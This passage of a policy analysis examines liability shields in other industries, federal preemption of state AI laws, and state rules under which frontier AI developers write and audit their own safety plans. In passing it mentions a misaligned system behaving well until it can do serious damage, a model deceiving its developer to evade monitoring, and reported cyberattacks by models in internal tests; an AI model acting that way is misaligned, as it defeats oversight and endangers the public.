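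This history is plausible, but it does not measure the effect of Section 230. The countries also differed in language, market size and access to investment, and Chander's Japanese example concerns copyright, which Section 230 does not cover. Copyright law gives a reason to doubt that the shield had to be so wide. Hollywood was organised enough to win a stricter rule, which protects a service only if it removes infringing material after a complaint. YouTube and Facebook grew under that rule. A similar rule for defamation would have been harder to apply, since a website can't easily check whether an accusation is true, but it would have helped people whose complaints were plainly justified.

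Section 230 left some victims with no claim against the company involved. Someone posted a false dating profile of the actress Christianne Carafano that included her real address, and the law barred her suit against the dating site. The site had removed the profile once it knew, so she would probably also have lost under a rule that made sites liable only for ignoring complaints. Section 230 mattered more in *Doe v. MySpace* (2008), in which a man had sexually assaulted a 14-year-old girl after meeting her through the site. She claimed that MySpace had been negligent, but Section 230 ended the case before any court decided whether it had been.

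Chander acknowledges these harms and notes that the victims were a dispersed group of the kind Olson expected to lose in politics. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Toward Clearer Conversation About Platform Liability* describes a similar trade-off, in which the shield protects lawful speech that nervous companies might remove but also lets them tolerate unlawful speech. Chander considers whether a direct subsidy would have helped the industry better and answers that only a very large one could have offset the legal risk. That may have been true of start-ups in 1996, but it is a weaker reason to keep the shield for companies that have since become some of the richest in the world.

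### Nuclear power's cap

In the 1950s electricity companies and reactor manufacturers told Congress that they would not build nuclear power stations without a limit on liability, because private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover to the private insurance. The Act capped liability at the combined total of $560 million, which was 8 per cent of the estimated property damage.

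Congress meant the arrangement to last ten years but has extended it repeatedly, most recently to 2065. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with an industry pool. If an accident costs more than the reactor's own insurance covers, the owners of all the other reactors contribute. By 2024 each reactor carried $500 million of insurance, and its owner could owe about $166 million towards any accident, making roughly $16 billion available in total. For a serious accident, the companies give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove fault.

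The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the worst at an American nuclear power station, led to about $71 million in insurance payments and legal costs. The pool has never had to pay. An accident like the one at Fukushima in Japan, where compensation has passed 10 trillion yen, would exhaust the pool several times over. Congress has promised to consider further help in that case but has not guaranteed it. Japan had set no cap on liability, but its government still had to provide the money because the operator could not.

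The cap is a subsidy because the companies do not pay to insure losses above it. Economists' estimates of its value vary widely. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year for each reactor under rules adopted in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected that figure to about $2.3 million in 1998. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000.

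They disagree because serious accidents have been too few for anyone to say with confidence how likely one is. Suppose an accident would cost $100 billion, of which the pool would pay $16 billion. The uncovered loss would average $840,000 a year for each reactor if the yearly chance of such an accident there is 1 in 100,000, and $8.4 million if it is 1 in 10,000.

The liability cap probably weakened safety less than it would have in another industry. A reactor's owner stands to lose the reactor in an accident, and cleaning up Three Mile Island cost about $1 billion. Government regulators also set safety rules, though until 1975 they worked for an agency whose other job was to promote nuclear power. The people living near a reactor bore the remaining risk, and they could do little to reduce it except move away.

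### Mortgage lenders before 2008

American mortgage lenders instead wanted Congress to reject new restrictions on risky lending. In the first half of 2002, Citigroup spent $3 million on lobbying against a predatory lending bill and on related issues. The bill failed. *A Fistful of Dollars* (Igan, Mishra and Tressel, 2011) reports that 93 per cent of bills for tighter regulation between 1999 and 2006 did not become law. That figure alone is weak evidence that lobbying worked, because most bills in Congress fail.

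For their main evidence, Igan and colleagues matched lobbying reports to records covering about 90 per cent of American mortgage lending, then compared lenders that had lobbied on mortgage rules with other lenders in the same city and year. The average loan was 1.97 times the borrower's income. Lenders that had lobbied lent more than the others, by about 0.15 times income, or an extra $9,000 for a household earning $60,000. They also expanded faster, and cities where they expanded more had more borrowers behind on their payments in 2008.

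Igan and colleagues tested whether lenders that lobbied were simply bolder in everything they did. Lenders that had lobbied on other financial issues, such as money laundering, did not show the same pattern of larger loans. When states passed laws against predatory lending, lenders that lobbied more also made deeper cuts to their large loans, which suggests that such rules restrained them. But Igan and colleagues do not claim that lobbying caused the risky lending, and they can't tell whether the lenders knew the danger or believed that house prices would hold up.

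The losses spread well beyond the lenders. Borrowers lost their homes, and taxpayers took on the risk of rescuing the banks, although the Treasury eventually recovered more than it had put in. Lenders that had lobbied on mortgage rules received almost 60 per cent of the rescue money. Many were very large, so the government might have rescued them even if they had not lobbied.

### Mixed results from tort reform

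American states have passed many general limits on injury claims, which supporters call tort reform. In *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths*, Rubin and Shepherd (2007) compared deaths from accidents other than road crashes across the states from 1981 to 2000. Caps on payments for pain and suffering, limits on product liability and two other reforms were associated with fewer deaths, while reforms that let defendants deduct what a victim's own insurance had paid were associated with more. Overall, Rubin and Shepherd linked the reforms to about 24,000 fewer deaths.

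Rubin and Shepherd suggest that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, kept doctors in practice and led people to take more care, but their data can't show which of these happened. Public Citizen's *New Report Claiming Connection Between Cutting Legal Rights and Accidental Deaths* (2005), a press release from a consumer group, called an early version of the research "junk science". The paper's own checks give a better reason for doubt. When Rubin and Shepherd allowed each state's death rate to follow its own trend, three of the four beneficial effects became indistinguishable from zero. One of these was the effect of product liability reform, which had accounted for about 16,800 of the deaths avoided. The caps on pain and suffering damages were still associated with fewer deaths, but less clearly.

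Rubin and Shepherd (2006) found the opposite overall result on the roads, estimating in *Tort Reform and Motor Vehicle Deaths* that the reforms led to about 7,500 more deaths. A driver can injure strangers who never agreed to the risk, whereas a patient or customer usually has some dealings with the doctor or company beforehand.

Studies of childbirth show that the type of reform matters. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, examined millions of American births between 1989 and 2001. Caps on payments for pain and suffering led to more Caesarean sections and complications. Doctors earned roughly twice as much for a Caesarean as for a normal delivery, so those who feared lawsuits less may have performed more of them. Reform of joint liability, the rule that lets a victim collect the full amount from any one of several defendants, reduced both Caesareans and complications. Under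 the reformed rule, a defendant owed the full amount only if at least half to blame, so each doctor's risk depended more on their own care. Neither type of reform had much effect on the babies' health. Carvell and Currie later found that joint liability reform was also associated with fewer accidental deaths overall, although Rubin and Shepherd had found no clear effect.

Other medical research is divided. *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?* (Yang, Studdert and Subramanian, 2012) found no link between reforms and bad birth outcomes. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black) found evidence that some non-fatal safety problems in hospitals became more common after states capped damages. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) reviewed more than 100 findings and concluded that caps on damages for pain and suffering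 did not generally make patients worse off. A hospital association funded the review, and some of the findings of no effect may come from studies too imprecise to detect one.

The evidence is clearer on who lost compensation. *The Demographics of Tort Reform* (Rubin and Shepherd, 2008) cites research showing that many reforms cut payments most for women, children, the elderly, disadvantaged minorities and poorer people. A cap on damages for pain and suffering has this effect because children and pensioners have little or no lost income to claim for.

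### Four conditions, and how far AI meets them

Four differences between these industries help explain why some limits on liability did less harm than others: whether victims could protect themselves, whether another source of compensation replaced the lawsuit, whether an independent regulator remained, and whether accidents were frequent enough to learn from. The table compares the four laws that limited liability on these points.

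| Law | Could victims protect themselves? | What replaced the lawsuit? | Did a regulator check safety? | Were accidents frequent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft, 1994 | Pilots could, passengers mostly not | Nothing | Yes, the FAA | Yes, 1,778 in the year before the law |
| Vaccines, 1986 | No | A no-fault fund | Yes, the FDA | Rare per dose, but over millions of doses |
| Section 230, 1996 | Seldom | Nothing, except a claim against the user | No | Yes |
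| Nuclear power, 1957 | No | Insurance and later a pool, up to the cap | Yes, but not independently until 1975 | No |

Four laws are too few to prove that these conditions are the right ones, but the reasons for them are fairly strong. The aviation law could reduce accidents because the people who lost the right to sue were often flying the plane and had some control over its safety. Congress let people on the ground, who had no such control, keep their claims. Vaccinated children had no control either, but the fund compensated them for much of what they lost. The regulator matters because it can require safety even when companies face no lawsuits, provided it does its own checking. The FAA later relied heavily on Boeing's staff when it approved the 737 MAX.

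Frequent accidents allow regulators, insurers and courts to correct a bad rule. A few months of injury reports were enough to raise concern about the rotavirus vaccine, whereas decades of nuclear power have not settled what the Price-Anderson cap is worth. Mortgage defaults also occurred regularly before 2008, but in small numbers and in a rising market, so they gave little warning of what would happen when house prices fell nationwide.

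Frontier AI meets few of these conditions. A person who uses a chatbot for tax advice can check the answer, but the victims of a blackout caused by an AI agent could not have prevented it. Neither Illinois SB 3444 nor the RISE Act included a compensation fund, and no American agency has to approve a frontier model before its release. Minor AI failures are common enough to study, which helps, but researchers may not learn much about disasters from them, particularly if a misaligned system behaves well until it has a chance to do serious damage.

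Some of the comparisons also fail for reasons not covered in the table. Helland and Tabarrok's result depends on the manufacturer having finished its work years earlier, but an AI developer that runs its model on its own computers can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off at any time. A liability shield would therefore reduce the care taken by the party best able to prevent the harm. Helland and Tabarrok also warn against extending their result to other products, because aviation is heavily regulated and owners have plenty of safety information.

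A vaccine fund works partly because doctors can list known injuries and say how soon they should appear. Nobody could write such a list for a general-purpose AI system, so an AI fund would have to decide case by case what the system had caused. An industry pool would be easier to design but harder to fund. Owners of more than 90 reactors share the nuclear pool, while five AI developers would have to pay about $3 billion each to raise $15 billion. The developers might also all face losses at once if they had made the same mistake, as the mortgage lenders did.

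Section 230 is the weakest precedent, although it comes from the most similar industry. It protects a company from claims over what other people write, but a chatbot generates its own replies. When a dating site published a false profile of Christianne Carafano, she could in theory have sued the person who wrote it. If a chatbot invented the same profile without being asked, the developer might be the only party she could sue.

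## Federal override of state AI laws

Christianne Carafano and the girl in the MySpace case sued under state law, which governs nearly all American injury claims. Section 230, a federal law, overrode their state claims, and Congress had created no federal claim to replace them. Because a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, a company that dislikes the laws of several states can seek one act of Congress to override them all. Since 2025, several AI developers, their investors and the White House have pressed for such an act, though they disagree about what Congress should enact in exchange.

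### How federal law displaces state law

Preemption is express when Congress writes it into a statute, and implied when a court infers it. A court may infer it because nobody could obey both the federal and the state law, because the state law obstructs a federal purpose, or because federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves no room for state rules.

Some federal laws let states set stricter rules. California, for example, can require employers to pay more than the federal minimum wage. But for the riskiest medical devices, federal law bars states from imposing any "requirement" that differs from the federal ones or adds to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter had burst in a patient's coronary artery, and the Supreme Court held that a negligence claim counted as a state requirement. Because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the catheter, the patient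 could not sue over its design, and the federal law provided no other compensation.

Congress can prevent that result with a savings clause, which lists the state laws that survive. Such a clause usually preserves ordinary injury claims, but not always. The 1966 car safety law provided that meeting a federal standard "does not exempt any person from any liability under common law". Alexis Geier sued Honda because her 1987 car had no driver's airbag, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against her despite that clause. Federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers phase in airbags alongside other devices, and the majority thought that a duty to fit airbags at once would obstruct that plan. The Court has since read the decision narrowly, but a developer could still try the same argument under a federal AI law that balances a model's benefits against its risks.

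California's AB 2013 shows how a federal override can remove a state duty without replacing it. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information. In June 2026 two members of Congress published a draft bill to override state laws on the development of AI models. A document from one sponsor's office listed AB 2013 among the laws the bill would displace, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's disclosure rules covered only companies with revenue above $50 million that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. A start-up with a small image generator would no longer have had to publish the summary California requires, and the federal rules would not have applied to it. An illustrator in Los Angeles could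 still have sued the start-up for copying her work, but she would have known less about whether she had a case.

### From a moratorium to a federal audit law

The first attempt in Congress to override state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium that House Republicans put into a 2025 budget bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that it would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the moratorium would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing". Negotiators cut it to five years, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed that year.

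President Trump responded in December 2025 with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on powers federal officials already had. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It directed the Commerce Department to identify onerous laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It also called for two federal agencies to consider whether their own rules or policies could displace state law.

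These measures depend on the courts, because a state law stays in force until a judge blocks it and an agency can preempt only within the authority Congress has given it. EPIC, the privacy group that helped write the model chatbot bill, has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But the order could discourage new laws even if the federal government wins no cases, since a state legislator may drop a bill that puts broadband money at risk.

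In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". The White House wanted to keep states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their zoning powers, control over their own use of AI, and general laws that protect children and consumers.

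The June draft followed this division but added federal duties. Its sponsors were Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. In return, the largest developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months.

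The draft's definition of development was a problem because it included fine-tuning a model and deciding before its release whether it was safe enough. For example, a state might forbid chatbots to tell children that they are sentient. This looks like a rule about how a company offers its product, which the draft allowed, but the company might have to fine-tune the model to comply. The Future of Privacy Forum warned that such laws would be hard to classify. Bullock praised the draft's federal rules but opposed the draft because he thought a court would probably read the clause as overriding more than the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

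### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would override state law on disclosure about catastrophic risks, third-party audits of how developers manage those risks, and the reporting of safety incidents. Unlike the June clause, this override has no expiry date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) confirms that the sponsors aimed it at laws like those of the same three states. AB 2013 would probably survive, because it concerns training data in general and not catastrophic risk.

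The federal duties increase with a developer's size. A company with more than $50 million in revenue that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years needs an annual audit. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in such spending must also retain a licensed assessor, who judges whether the company's precautions are adequate. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and help enforce the rules.

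The bill would still block more state rules than it replaces. It would bar states from requiring AI developers to report safety incidents, whatever the model, but its own reporting duty covers only developers of frontier models. A specialised model for designing viruses might need far less computing power than the federal threshold. If someone stole it, the bill would not require its developer to tell anyone, and no state could pass an AI law requiring a report.

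The bill's wording also leaves unclear which state laws it would block. It bars state laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that duties already in force are not new. Developers would reply that the sponsors' summary names California's law as a target. Read literally, the clause would block the milder laws that states have passed but still let a state forbid the release of a dangerously unsafe model, a harsher measure that no state has passed, because such a ban is not a disclosure, audit or reporting requirement.

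The savings clause protects "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers, so negligence claims against developers should survive unless a court accepts the kind of argument that defeated Geier. But the bill bars negligence claims against licensed assessors under any state's law, even if an assessor carelessly approved a model that then caused a disaster. Victims could sue the assessor only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

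Some specialists welcomed the changes. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected that a market of licensed assessors would take years to develop. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write the main rules, but the preemption clause contains no corresponding delay, so state audit requirements could end before federal ones work.

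### The Senate draft and the new Congress

Senators from both parties discussed a stronger federal law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a draft by John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would override state AI laws and give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge that decision in court.

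The senators had published no text, so nobody outside the talks could tell whether an injured person could sue for a breach of this duty. If only the government could enforce the duty, and the law displaced state negligence law, victims could end up with fewer rights under a law that sounds stricter. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled and the senators might not introduce a bill before the election.

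Other members of Congress want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025, would let people injured by AI products sue under federal law. It would override state law only where the two conflict and let states adopt stronger protections. Injured people would gain a federal claim and keep their existing ones, but developers would still face differing state laws.

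None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since 23 July. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then control both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects Democratic control to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks it could bring a federal standard.

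The president can veto any bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override him. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour lighter regulation. The threat could also result in no law, because Democrats can refuse to give up state laws for weak federal rules and the president can veto strong ones. State laws stay in force meanwhile, which gives developers a reason to accept more federal regulation than they would have in 2025.

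### Reverse federalism

OpenAI has a plan it calls "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that copy one another, and Congress then adopts the shared rules and displaces state laws on the same subject. Its 2 June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the foundation for a federal law.

The first stage resembles the spread of a model bill. Like the company behind the Michigan asbestos bill, OpenAI wants every state to adopt the same law, but it wants the process to end in a federal ceiling. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists what states should copy: published safety frameworks with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits. Lehane warns against "policy creep" beyond these elements, and against states managing major national security risks or conducting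 highly technical reviews.

The blueprint would preempt state laws that "seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". Elsewhere it describes the most severe risks as cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; and AI that speeds up its own development. States would keep authority over areas "including" youth protection, electricity and environmental policy, and AI education. That list leaves out privacy, discrimination and fraud, although "including" suggests it is not complete.

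The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, published a clause-by-clause critique of OpenAI's blueprint under the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Khan warns that unless Congress precisely defines "the same frontier safety risks", companies and states will spend years fighting over the phrase in court. For instance, a state law against AI-written phishing emails could count as fraud prevention or as regulation of a cyber risk.

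OpenAI proposes that, in exchange for preemption, the most capable models undergo a federal evaluation before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, would carry it out once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes to a model but could not block its release. If CAISI missed its deadline, for example because it was understaffed, the developer could release the model without penalty.

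Khan objects mainly to the timing. Congress can end state laws on the day a bill takes effect, but CAISI does not yet have agreed methods for measuring loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development. Federal rules can also take longer than planned. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI's blueprint does place preemption after the comprehensive federal framework is "in place". If Congress took that to mean the evaluations must be working, not merely enacted, most of the gap Khan describes would disappear.

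The blueprint also opposes "blanket safe harbors" from liability for severe harms, a clear change from the Illinois bill OpenAI had supported in April. But this position takes up a single sentence, which does not specify whether Congress should keep negligence claims under state law, replace them with a federal claim, or limit them in some way short of a blanket shield.

### Testing the case for uniformity

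Supporters of a national rule most often complain about the cost of differing state laws. Representative Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, contrasted its uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Representative Jay Obernolte's office. Lehane argues that differing laws divert money from safety, especially at start-ups.

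The frontier laws that states have enacted give this argument little support. Only three states have them, and Bullock describes their transparency provisions as substantially identical. They apply to developers of frontier models, so most start-ups have no obligations under them. The differences between the laws are manageable. California allows 15 days to report most serious incidents, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, so a developer that always reports within 72 hours satisfies all three. The burden would be much greater if one state required what another prohibited, but the Future of Privacy Forum describes no such conflict.

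Differences between state laws are a bigger problem for chatbots, because states disagree on how often a chatbot must disclose that it is not human, which products the rules cover, and what a company must know about a user's age. A small company could spend a lot on lawyers before it released anything. Yet the FRONTIER Act and OpenAI's blueprint would set uniform rules where state laws already agree and leave child safety to the states, even though differences there cost companies more.

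The argument from expertise is better. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but Bullock points out that its law gives no agency explicit power to define what that means. Developers choose and pay the auditors, so auditors may compete to be the least troublesome. The Commerce Department could license auditors, set minimum standards and remove those who did poor work. It could also set a minimum quality for published safety frameworks. Bullock says xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, complies with California's law by publishing a "barebones" document.

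The federal government also has a national security role that no state can fill, because it has classified intelligence, weapons experts and the power to restrict exports. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model because of its cyber capabilities, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock argues that the government had to improvise because Congress had given it no suitable powers. State laws did not cause that problem, so repealing them would not have solved it.

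Expertise and security are reasons to pass a federal law, but they do not by themselves justify a ceiling on state rules. The Commerce Department could license auditors while Illinois continued to require audits, and Illinois could accept a federal audit as proof of compliance. The practical case for a ceiling is that Congress might not pass a federal law without one. Bullock would accept Congress displacing state rules on transparency, audits and incidents if it also enacted strong federal rules on the same subjects. That seems reasonable if the federal rules are working before the state ones end.

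Another argument for a federal ceiling is that one state should not decide for the others. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a California rule about training affects people in Ohio, who cannot vote in California. A Lawfare essay from the debate over California's SB 1047 urged Congress to preempt state laws on model development for this reason. The objection is fair when a state rule would stop a model from being trained, but it has less force against a duty to publish a safety report, which people in Ohio can also read.

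### Testing the case for state variation

States can try different rules and see which work. California began with disclosure, New York adopted similar rules with a shorter reporting period, and Illinois added audits. Congress has learned from them, since Bullock found that the June draft copied some of California's wording almost verbatim. If Illinois had followed California exactly, as a strict version of reverse federalism would require, Congress would have had no state audit law to build on.

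But these experiments have been cautious. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares bills up to June 2026, found that the strictest state bills failed while more modest ones passed. California's governor, for example, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and signed a milder law a year later. This pattern weakens the fear that one state will impose extreme rules on everyone, but it also means that states have mostly tested variations on the same idea. California's law has been in force only since January 2026, which is too short a time to learn whether it prevents harm.

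States have a stronger claim to regulate as a backstop when Congress doesn't act. Three states enacted safety laws for frontier developers while Congress rejected a moratorium and failed to agree on anything else. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the existing floor of state law into "a federal ceiling". In one respect, his complaint applies more strongly to the July bill, which lacks the June draft's provision that the bar on state laws would lapse after three years unless Congress renewed it.

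That difference matters because Baumgartner and his colleagues found that defenders of existing policy have an advantage. Developers who wanted to keep states out would have to persuade Congress to act again if the ceiling were temporary, whereas with a permanent ceiling they would only have to stop Congress from acting, even if AI systems had become far more dangerous and the federal rules had not kept up.

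## Safety rules that companies write and auditors check

The state laws that Congress may override require a frontier developer to write, publish and follow a plan for avoiding catastrophes. The state can fine a developer that breaks or misrepresents its plan, but no official approves the plan or sets the level of safety it must achieve. If the fuel-tank rule of 1969 had worked this way, Ford would have chosen the speed of its own crash test, published its choice, and risked a fine only if it failed to run the test it had described.

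California introduced the requirement that developers write their own safety plans in SB 53 in September 2025. New York followed in December with the RAISE Act, and Illinois added outside auditors in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill's engrossed text, lists ten subjects a plan must cover. These include how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight.

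### How the three laws converged

According to the law firm Steptoe, early proposals for SB 53, the milder successor to the vetoed SB 1047, included third-party audits, but the final text did not. An analysis by the California Legislature lists other late changes. Legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, exempted false statements that developers made reasonably and in good faith, and kept risk assessments of internal models out of public view. They also required developers to report some kinds of incidents only if they actually cause harm.

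The Illinois text contains the same narrowing. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model does, the theft is a reportable incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Until then, the developer could stay silent even while the police still had a chance of recovering the weights.

Similarly, a loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. A separate clause requires no injury, but it covers only a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that three of Anthropic's models carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. These clauses might not cover those attacks. Anthropic disclosed them, but a less candid company might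 decide that it did not have to.

The bill that New York legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model if the release would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul got the legislature to agree to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewrite dropped the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

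The table compares the three laws, with New York's as amended.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with plans and audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | Training used more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
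| Catastrophe | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same | Same |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, and none of the laws lets an injured person sue for a breach of the safety rules. But Illinois's SB 315 expressly preserves rights under other laws, so a careless developer can publish everything it requires and still lose a negligence case. The failed SB 3444 would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they published similar documents.

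### How a weak plan can comply

Suppose a developer plans to test its model on 20 hacking tasks based on attacks on a power grid, and to add safeguards only if the model completes at least 19. The model completes 18, so the developer releases it without safeguards. Most security experts would be appalled. But the developer has explained its threshold, run its assessment and followed its plan. The Illinois auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, and could truthfully report that it had.

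The developer could also change the threshold after seeing the result. If a test shows that the model can complete 19 tasks, the developer can raise the threshold to 20 and release the model. It then has 30 days to publish the new plan and a justification for the change. Readers who compare the two plans might be suspicious, but the law does not require the justification to be convincing.

The penalties also discourage ambitious promises. A developer that commits to outside testing of every model and skips one test risks a fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own plan, while a competitor that never made the promise would owe nothing. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to promise only what it is sure to do. The maximum fine is small, at less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for any company with the fullest duties, but being caught breaking a safety promise could also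 damage a company's reputation.

These laws still achieve something. Because xAI had to publish its "barebones" plan, critics such as Bullock could see how thin it was. Employees who work on catastrophic risk can report a broken promise, and the law forbids the company to retaliate. In Illinois the auditor will have access to unredacted documents and must assess whether the company has given senior staff the power to carry out the plan. This should make it harder to publish an impressive plan and then ignore it. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to independent verification, but the auditor mainly verifies the company's compliance.

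The law does a little to stop auditors from competing to be the least troublesome. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the audit's result. But the developer still decides whether to hire the same auditor the next year.

### The case for leaving the plan to the company

Defenders of the design reply that officials do not know enough to write better rules, and that any rules they did write would soon be out of date. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of legal thresholds, many of which counted the computing used to train a model because developers were mostly making models more capable by training them on more data. Developers then found that further training on reasoning problems could greatly improve a finished model. Ball argues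 that many thresholds would have missed these reasoning models, though they were plainly at the frontier.

Illinois now fixes that problem by also counting the computing used in later training, but its threshold does not account for AI methods becoming more efficient. Ball estimates that their efficiency improves by about 400 per cent a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today could be matched in a year with about 2 × 10^25, well below the threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites a projection that about 30 models will cross the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The threshold could therefore miss a dangerous model while covering many that are no longer remarkable.

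This is a strong argument against writing a detailed technical code into a statute, but a weaker one for rules that set no standard at all. The builders of the first passenger lifts had to use due diligence, and courts could apply that duty without a table of approved cable strengths. The prohibition that New York dropped similarly required only that the risk not be unreasonable. It specified no test or score, so its meaning could have changed as knowledge improved. But a developer might not have learned what counted as unreasonable until an official or a court decided, perhaps years after it had released the model.

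### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Regulators in other industries have long relied on companies to do some of the checking. The FAA, which must approve every new airliner design in the United States, lets qualified Boeing employees act on its behalf while they remain on Boeing's payroll. This arrangement was part of the system that approved the 737 MAX. Two of those planes crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people.

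In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The House transportation committee found in 2020 that Boeing had learned of the danger years earlier. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated at the wrong moment, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing assumed in its safety assessments that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found that Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

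Boeing also made MCAS much more powerful during development. The FAA specialists who decided what pilots should learn about the plane did not know this, and they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those specialists, although a jury later acquitted one of them. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, 39 per cent of respondents reported undue pressure.

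Both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the plane had complied with the regulations. The committee thought this made matters worse, because a system that could approve such a plane without breaking its rules was itself defective. An AI developer could likewise comply with its safety plan and still release an unsafe product. This could happen more easily than in aviation, which has detailed federal standards, because AI developers write their own.

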